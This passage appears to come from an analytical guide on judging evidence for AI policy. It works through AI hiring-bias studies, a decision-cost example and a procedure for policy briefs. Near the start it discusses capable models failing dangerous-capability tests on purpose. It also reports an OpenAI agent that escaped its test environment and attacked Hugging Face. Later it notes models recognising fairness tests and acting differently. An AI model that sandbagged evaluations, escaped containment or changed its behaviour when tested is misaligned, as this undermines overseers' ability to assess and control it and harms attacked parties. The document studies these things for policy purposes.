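A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if capable models sometimes fail on purpose. Suppose that a model without the capability always fails the test, and a model with it fails 5% of the time by accident. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20 in favour of the model lacking the capability. If capable models also fail on purpose half of the time, their failure rate rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.9. We would therefore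 assign moderate certainty at best to the claim that the model lacks the capability.

Five months after the Report came out, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notice for days. The incident is hard to reconcile with the Report's subheading "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible", although it was not loss of control in the Report's sense, because people stopped it.

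Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions. For example, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, November 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. The UN produced the first major international assessment of the Hugging Face attack.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This standard describes how the members reached agreement, but not how they judged the quality of a study. A first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

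The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including effects on jobs and the effectiveness of AI governance. The list is in effect a crude certainty rating with two levels. Yet the panel does conclude from evidence about jobs that institutions shape AI's effects. It contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark. The difference could instead come from comparing young workers with all workers, since Bengio and colleagues cite a US study that also found no overall effect.

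Agreement between the two assessments may add little evidence, because they are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the panel, and at least two other members were senior advisers to the Report. The panel also cites the Report as evidence, and its reference list includes the 2026 edition twice, under different numbers.

The panel can also publish short thematic briefs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, which allows extensive review but would be far too slow for AI.

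The first brief, in September 2026, was about the Hugging Face attack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, and it does not treat the uncertainty as reassurance. This is a sensible way to use a single case. But the release also says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and a claim about a trend needs more than one incident to support it.

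In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the attack was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and object that the panel treats it as a failure of the model's alignment. The press release says the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but calls the agent's goals the graver concern. As with the wrongful arrests, both causes can be real. The attack probably would not have happened if the agent had behaved as intended, or if OpenAI had contained it properly.

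Tucker and colleagues also criticize the panel as opaque. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. A published method for rating evidence would help with both complaints, because outsiders could check the panel's judgments without trusting its members.

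Future editions will also need to avoid counting this incident twice. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) appears to be a second entry for the same attack, added three days after the first. The Report plots the OECD monitor's counts, so duplicates could exaggerate a trend.

### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments say that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". We can set it out as an argument:

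1. Evidence about AI's effects on society takes time to collect.
2. AI systems change quickly, so the evidence often describes systems that companies have already replaced.
3. If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt rules that are useless or harmful.
4. If they wait until it is clear, serious harm may already have happened.
5. Therefore, both acting early and waiting are risky.

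The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks three to eight times as long after a year. A trial that takes two years to run and publish would therefore describe much weaker agents than those in use when it appears.

Bengio and colleagues give equal weight to premises 3 and 4. The UN panel's version mentions only that the evidence may come too late, which makes early action seem safer than it is. At the launch of the preliminary report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That advice may be right, but it does not follow from the dilemma alone. It also depends on judging that waiting would do more harm than acting wrongly, which will be true of only some measures.

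The argument also leaves out a third option, which is for governments to get evidence sooner. They can fund independent tests, protect outside researchers from legal threats, and require companies to report incidents.

### How much evidence to require before regulating

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have had funding from the companies that regulation would affect.

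A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the exact version of the rule of three. Even the whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful flights before the accident are compatible with a rate as high as 12%.

Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. An industry would ask for more research whether or not its product was harmful, so the likelihood ratio of the request is close to 1. The examples also leave out false alarms, since the danger turned out to be real in all of them. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu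 pandemic that never came. It stopped after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

The strongest worry on the other side is that weak evidence could justify almost any rule. Someone can describe a possible catastrophe for every powerful technology, so if a plausible story is enough, regulators have no obvious place to stop. A mistaken rule could keep a useful medical tool from patients, and that loss is hard to see because nobody reports the treatment they did not get. Large companies can afford lawyers for complicated rules, while small competitors may give up. Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Casper and colleagues quote several people with related concerns, including the investor Martin Casado, who wants to know how much risk AI adds to that of existing technology (its marginal risk) before governments create new rules.

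Casper and colleagues partly answer this worry by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation, such as a ban on a particular use, limits what developers can do with their systems. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to introduce reporting sooner. They list 15 process measures, and by their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

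Casper and colleagues present this as a criticism of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. They note that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not list. But the two sides are closer than this criticism suggests, because the 2024 article asks for "a high evidentiary standard" only when a policy is "highly committal". It also supports incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no specific role. Both groups could therefore accept requiring stronger evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule.

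Casper and colleagues call the downside of accidentally making some companies register "practically negligible". This is probably right for one form, but 15 separate duties could be a real burden for a small developer. The reports help only if a regulator has the staff to read them.

### The same evidence can justify one measure and not another

The strength of the evidence depends on the studies, but whether it is strong enough for a government to act on also depends on what the action costs, how much harm it would prevent and whether the government can reverse it. People who argue about whether there is "enough evidence" on AI often agree about the studies but disagree about whether they justify a particular action.

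Suppose an AI product may cause a harm that, if real, would cost society $100 million a year for ten years. A ban would prevent 90% of the harm but cost $30 million a year in lost benefits. A one-year programme of incident reporting and research would cost $5 million and prevent nothing by itself, but it would show whether the harm is real.

If *p* is the chance that the harm is real, the expected cost of doing the research first and then banning the product only if necessary is, in millions of dollars,

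5 + *p* × (100 + 9 × (30 + 10)) = 5 + 460*p*

The 100 is the harm during the year of research. In each of the other nine years, the ban costs 30 and the remaining harm is 10.

| Policy | Expected cost if *p* is 5% | Expected cost if *p* is 50% | Better than no action if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $50 million | $500 million | |
| Research for a year, then a ban if the harm is real | $28 million | $235 million | 0.9% |
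| Research during a one-year ban, extended only if the harm is real | $53.5 million | $220 million | 5.6% |
| Ban for ten years, whatever the evidence | $305 million | $350 million | 33% |

At 5%, the research is well worth its cost, while a ten-year ban would cost about six times as much as doing nothing. At 50%, every policy is better than doing nothing, and the one-year ban is best.

The government can decide on the research and the ten-year ban without knowing *p* precisely. If experts' estimates range from 1% to 20%, the research is worthwhile at every value in that range and the ten-year ban at none. Whether the one-year ban is worthwhile depends on which expert is right.

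Waiting for research is a mistake if the harm could come suddenly. Suppose the entire $1 billion loss would happen in the first year. The research would finish too late to help, but a one-year ban without research would have an expected cost of $30 million + 0.05 × $100 million = $35 million, compared with $50 million for doing nothing. The case for acting on weak evidence is stronger for sudden disasters than for harms that build up slowly.

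The example also assumes that governments lift bans once evidence shows that a product is safe enough. If they never do, a one-year ban becomes a ten-year ban, and the chance of harm needed to justify it rises from 5.6% to 33%. An expiry date in the law would help prevent this. A ban can also make research harder, because it leaves fewer users to study.

Governments and companies can also agree in advance on which evidence would trigger which measure. People who disagree about how likely a harm is can still accept the same rule, since each side expects the evidence to support its view. In 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated safety frameworks, some of which set thresholds for restricting a model. But the UN panel points out that developers define these thresholds themselves, without standardized tests or outside verification.

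## A procedure for a review or policy brief, worked on AI hiring

Rules that link evidence to action only work if someone has summarized the evidence fairly. A reviewer can do this in nine steps:

1. State one claim of one kind.
2. Search for evidence that could count against it.
3. Trace each important figure to its source.
4. Group sources that share data.
5. Extract an effect size or a rate from each group.
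6. Pool the results if they estimate the same thing, and otherwise put them in a table.
7. Judge severity separately.
8. Rate the certainty.
9. Say what would change the conclusion.

We can try the steps on a question that many briefs ask: do AI systems discriminate in hiring?

### Choosing a claim

"Discriminate" has at least two meanings in US law. A system might treat two identical applications differently because of the applicants' race. Or it might apply the same rule to everyone and still reject one group at a higher rate, which lawyers call disparate impact. For example, a tool that marks down gaps in employment could disadvantage people who took medical leave, even if it has no information about disability. Experiments that change only the name on an application can detect the first kind of discrimination but not the second.

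One claim that evidence could contradict is that when a US employer asks a current language model whether to advance an applicant, the model is less likely to recommend it if the application has a typically Black name than if the same application has a typically White name. The claim that the model is more biased than the recruiters it replaces is a separate one.

### Searching for both answers

A search for "AI hiring bias" will mostly find articles that report bias, so the reviewer should also search for terms such as "no significant difference" and "favours women". Results vary considerably across nine experiments from 2024 to 2026 in which researchers changed or randomly assigned signals of race or gender.

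Four of them give enough detail to compare. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used models to rank résumés by their similarity to job descriptions. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarizes an experiment by An and colleagues, in which five models scored résumés out of 100. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models for a yes or no on each application. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage.

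| Experiment | Size | Result for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 models, over 3 million comparisons | White names ahead in 85% of significance tests, or Black names ahead in 52%, depending on how the researchers chose the names |
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | 5 models, about 361,000 résumés | GPT-3.5's scores compared with White men: Black women +0.38, White women +0.22, Black men −0.30 |
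| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 24,024 pairs of applications each | One 2023 model favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points; 13 later models favoured Black names by 0.1 to 3.0 points, four of them not significantly |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models, 40,726 requests across the three fields | Black names 0.2 points less likely to make the shortlist (95% interval from 0.5 less to 0.2 more) |

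The other five report mixed results. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit in which 11 models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men. *JobFair* (2024) found significant gender bias in seven of ten models. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had less bias by race and gender but still favoured some educational backgrounds. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the direction of bias depended on the model, the type of résumé and the group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some wording in job adverts lowered the scores of women or non-White candidates, mainly because the researchers had stated the candidate's race or gender outright.

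### Tracing the 85%

GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reported that models favoured White-associated names "85% of the time". The trade publication HR Dive wrote that the models did this across 550 real résumés. A reader could easily conclude that White applicants win 85% of comparisons.

In the original article, 85.1% is the share of significance tests in which White names were over-represented among the top 10% of résumés. It is therefore a vote count and doesn't measure how large the advantage was. Wilson and Caliskan describe 27 tests, one for each combination of nine occupations and three models. The percentages probably cover more tests, because Black names were ahead in 8.6%, which would be 2.3 tests out of 27.

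The direction also depended on the choice of names. In the main analysis, the White names were more common than the Black names, in proportion to the US population. With equally common names, Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The first comparison may be closer to what applicants experience, while the second better separates race from name familiarity. A brief that quotes only the 85% leaves out the second result.

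### Grouping the sources

The two news stories and the original article count as one source. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the later journal article by An and colleagues, and VoxDev's summary also count as one source, because all three describe the same experiment.

Results within one experiment can share errors too. All three of Wilson and Caliskan's models derive from one base model, Mistral-7B. Gao and colleagues gave the same applications to all 14 models, so an unusual set of names would affect every result. Vohra and Ravikiran used different names and applications, and their experiment shares only one model, Qwen3.5, with Gao and colleagues' experiment. Agreement between those two experiments is therefore fairly good evidence.

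### Extracting effect sizes

The difference in the share of applicants who advance is the most useful measure here, because standardized effects can mislead when scores barely vary. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports values of *d* above 2, but explains that some models gave almost the same score every time. On a 100-point scale, a two-point gap gives *d* = 2 if the standard deviation is one point, but only 0.2 if it is ten points.

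A review or brief should give the base rate alongside any gap in percentage points, because a similar gap can matter much more when few people advance. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 advanced about 92.1% of applicants with White names and 89.9% of those with Black names. Applicants with Black names were about 2% less likely to advance, but about 28% more likely to be rejected (10.1 / 7.9). Gao and colleagues note that this gap of about 2.2 points is larger than the 1.6 points other researchers found at 108 large US employers. In a 2004 experiment with human employers, where few applications got callbacks, a gap of 3.2 points meant that applications with White names got 50% more callbacks.

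A small average gap can also hide many decisions that changed with the name. GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black names by a non-significant 0.14 percentage points, but it answered differently for the two applicants in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs (7.4%), favouring the White name in 871 and the Black name in 904. GPT-3.5 did so less often, in 5.8% of pairs. Some of these differences may be random, and sending the same application twice would show how many.

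Averages across men and women can hide opposite effects as well. An and colleagues estimated what would happen if employers advanced everyone to whom GPT-3.5 gave at least 80 points. Compared with White men, Black women's chances would rise by 1.7 points and White women's by 1.4, while Black men's would fall by 1.4. With equal numbers of men and women, the averages are

Black applicants: (1.7 − 1.4) / 2 = 0.15

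White applicants: (1.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.70

A comparison by race alone would show a gap of 0.55 points, less than half the penalty for Black men, and would hide the fact that Black women did best. Wilson and Caliskan also found a disadvantage for Black men, whose names came behind White men's in all 27 tests, although the White names were more common.

### Pooling or tabulating

The average gap across the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested is 0.6 points in favour of Black names. A table of each model's gap is better than this average, which is not useful because an employer uses a particular model and the gaps run from 2.1 points one way to 3.0 the other. Nobody knows how widely employers use each model, so we cannot weight the average by use.

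A tally would be worse than the average. Ten of the 14 models had a significant racial gap, so a reviewer could accurately write that "most models are racially biased" without mentioning that nine of the ten favoured Black names.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. Only one of their models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of a general change. That model favoured men by 1.9 points in their experiment, but An and colleagues found that it scored women higher, so the direction can depend on the test as well as the model.

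Vohra and Ravikiran found other signs that results depend on the test. When models had to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, they tied them every time. When asked what such requests were for, the models usually described a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.

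### How many decisions AI shapes

Figures on how many employers use AI also need tracing. Wilson and Caliskan cite an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use some AI assistance in hiring decisions. Santoro gives the same percentage for applicant tracking systems, which store and sort applications and may not use AI. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, a personnel software company. But *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, puts the share at two-thirds. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a professional society's figure that about one in four organizations use automation or AI in hiring.

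We need to know how many applications AI scores or rejects, and none of these figures measures that. Santoro points out that employers do not have to disclose this number, vendors do not report it and no regulator tracks it. According to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Workday, employers received more than 356 million applications through its software in 2024. However, employers must switch on the AI features themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled a feature at issue and nearly 500 had not. About 18% had therefore enabled one, but these employers are not a random sample.

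A brief can give the harm per million applications even when the total number that AI screens is unknown. If AI screens a million applications from one group and lowers their chance of advancing by one percentage point, 10,000 fewer will advance. An and colleagues estimate that about 150,000 Black men could be affected in the United States. They applied the bias of GPT-3.5 to the whole US labour force, so their figure describes a scenario and is not a count of people who have lost a chance.

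### What the Workday case has decided

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that companies using Workday's AI tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and other plaintiffs claim that the software disproportionately harms Black applicants, women, older people and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and argues that employers make the decisions.

The court has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but has let claims of disparate impact proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that the judge found it plausible that Workday acted as an agent of employers. HR Dive reports that she ruled in March 2026 that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, and that in June she allowed several claims under California law but dismissed one of the race claims.

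None of these rulings found that the software discriminates. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a court considering a motion to dismiss decides whether there would be a valid claim if every allegation were true. The fact that a claim survives the motion is therefore almost no evidence that the allegations are true.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but this is not a count of victims either. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. It also notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. That is only weak evidence in Workday's favour, because the plaintiffs' figures imply about 13 applications for every job offer, so most applications would end in rejection or silence with or without the features.

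Better evidence exists, but it isn't public. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. A company would probably want to keep test results like these private whatever they showed, so we should not treat Workday's refusal to share them as a sign of bias.

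### Judging severity

Losing one callback is usually a minor harm, but a long period without work is not. The experiments used invented applicants or public résumés, so they could not measure either harm. Someone who sends 100 applications to employers whose model has a gap of two percentage points would lose two callbacks on average. If many employers use the same model, the harm could fall more heavily on some people because the model may reject them repeatedly.

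Some readers will consider any racial gap serious, however small, because equal treatment is a right. That is a reasonable position, but it is a value judgment, and the brief should present it as one.

### Rating certainty and planning for new evidence

The evidence for the claim about Black and White names starts at high certainty because the experiments control what differs between applications. We would lower it to moderate because each experiment tried few ways of asking the question and models may behave differently when a test is obvious. For the 13 newer models Gao and colleagues tested, and for the average of Vohra and Ravikiran's five, the intervals rule out an advantage for White names of more than about half a point. So the claim as we stated it is probably false for most current models in these tests, or the effect is very small.

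We would lower the rating to very low for hiring software in use, because vendors may use other kinds of models, employers configure them differently, and a recruiter may accept or ignore the result. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which people screened résumés with AI recommendations, suggests that people do not reliably correct a biased recommendation.

Two findings would change our conclusion. One would be a penalty of at least one point for Black men in current models, found by two separate teams. The other would be a gap between groups that widens when employers switch on an AI feature, compared with employers that leave it off. Detecting a one-point difference between two groups, when about 10% of applicants advance, takes roughly

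7.84 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² ≈ 14,000 applicants per group

for 80% power. Comparing the change over time across two sets of employers would take several times more, but a large vendor has far more applications than that. Workday told the court that the data in the case contain no ages, so a study would also need information about applicants' groups.

The hearing on 9 March 2027 should not change the conclusion by itself, because it is about whether applicants can sue as a group.

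### The finished table and paragraph

| Claim | Independent sources | Estimate | Exposure | Severity | Certainty | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some language models favour one race when only the name differs | 3 experiments | Usually 0 to 3 percentage points, in either direction | Unknown | Usually a lost callback | High, for tests | Models now in use |
| Current language models favour White names over Black names | 2 experiments | Probably under 0.5 points | Unknown | Usually a lost callback | Moderate, for tests | Results for Black men; other ways of asking |
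| Language models favour White men over Black men | 2 experiments | 1.4 points in GPT-3.5; White men ahead in all 27 tests of three other models | Unknown | Usually a lost callback | Low | Current models |
| Hiring software in use disadvantages a protected group | No public measurements; one undecided lawsuit | None | About 18% of employers in the lawsuit had a disputed feature on | From a lost callback to long unemployment | Very low | Results by group; number of applications screened |

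A policymaker could read this paragraph instead:

> In tests, some AI models treat job applications differently when only the name changes, but they do not all favour the same group. In the largest comparison, one model from 2023 favoured White names by 2 percentage points, while 13 newer models favoured Black names by up to 3 points or showed no clear difference. Another test of five recent models found no clear difference. In two earlier experiments, most of the older models tested favoured White men over Black men. We have not found separate results for Black men in current models. We are moderately certain about the test results but do not know whether hiring software in use discriminates. A lawsuit against Workday has not settled that question, and companies do not have to report how many applications their AI screens or how each group fares.

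A count of papers would have produced something like this:

> Seven of nine recent studies found that AI discriminates by race or gender in hiring, and one found that it favours White candidates 85% of the time.

At least three of the seven studies found advantages for women or minorities, but a minister who read the second version would probably conclude that AI consistently harms both groups. If a regulator acted on that conclusion and told companies to raise the scores of all Black applicants, a model that already favoured them by 1.6 points would become more biased.

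### What the procedure costs

The full procedure takes much longer than counting abstracts because someone has to read the methods of every important study. The 85% figure shows why reading a news summary is not enough. Extracting effects and combining them correctly also takes statistical training, which a small policy team may lack. The effort is easiest to justify for a decision that would be expensive or hard to reverse.

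A neat table can also make weak evidence look precise. Our "under 0.5 points" comes from a few sets of names and instructions, and another set might give a different limit. Reviewers should round their estimates and write "unknown" instead of guessing. When they copy an estimate into a speech or summary, they should include its certainty rating.

### A version for a brief due in a week

A reviewer who has only a week can shorten the search and skip the pooling, but should still state the claim precisely and trace the main figures to their sources.

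- **Day 1:** Write the claim and what would count against it. Find a recent systematic review or, if there is none, the two or three largest studies.
- **Day 2:** Search only for contrary results.
- **Day 3:** Trace the three figures that matter most to the conclusion.
- **Day 4:** Fill in the table, with one row per claim.
- **Day 5:** Ask a colleague to rate the certainty independently, then write the paragraph and state how limited the search was.

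For AI hiring, the two 2026 experiments and the original article behind the 85% would have been enough to reach roughly the same conclusion about Black and White names. A reviewer who read only these three sources could easily have missed An and colleagues' estimate of how much Black men lose, and should not claim that the brief covers every group.

### Where AI tools can help

| Task | What an AI tool can do | What a person should check |
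|---|---|---|
| Searching | Suggest synonyms and search terms | Whether the search finds studies already known to be relevant |
| Screening | Sort thousands of abstracts | A random sample of the rejected ones |
| Extracting data | Fill in a first draft of the table | Every number, against the original page |
| Grouping and classifying | Suggest categories and shared datasets | Each suggestion |
| Rating and writing | Look for errors in a person's draft | The final rating and every conclusion |

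*ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, collects evidence on several of these tasks. In one test, AI-written searches found a median of 85% of the relevant studies, so half of the searches missed 15% or more. In a review of opioid policies, GPT-4 rejected 41,742 of 43,480 articles, which left far fewer to read. The researchers found no wrongly rejected articles in their final check, but the upper confidence limit was 5%. If that is a share of the rejected articles, up to 2,087 relevant ones could have been wrongly rejected, more than the 1,738 articles that remained. Checking a larger sample would lower the limit.

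Mistakes in extraction are harder to notice because the output looks complete. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) tried using language models to extract measures against AI risks from 13 documents. The models sometimes invented, merged or left out items, so people did the extraction instead. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion.

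AI summaries of research need particular care in a brief. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which AI summaries of scientific work were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalize too broadly. Such a summary could turn "GPT-3.5 favoured White names in this test" into "AI favours White applicants". Kitchenham and colleagues also warn that language models may favour the outcomes that most papers report and ignore minority findings, which would have the same effect as counting papers.

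Several of these tests used GPT-4 or other older models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But good test scores can overstate how well a tool works if the model saw the test reviews in training. Kitchenham and colleagues cite a review of 29 papers on AI screening, in which only one of the papers that tested on published reviews reported choosing reviews the model could not have seen. A reviewer can avoid this problem by testing the tool on the new review. Two people could screen 200 abstracts by hand, compare their choices with the tool's, and look closely at any relevant study it rejected, since a study missed at this stage may never be found.
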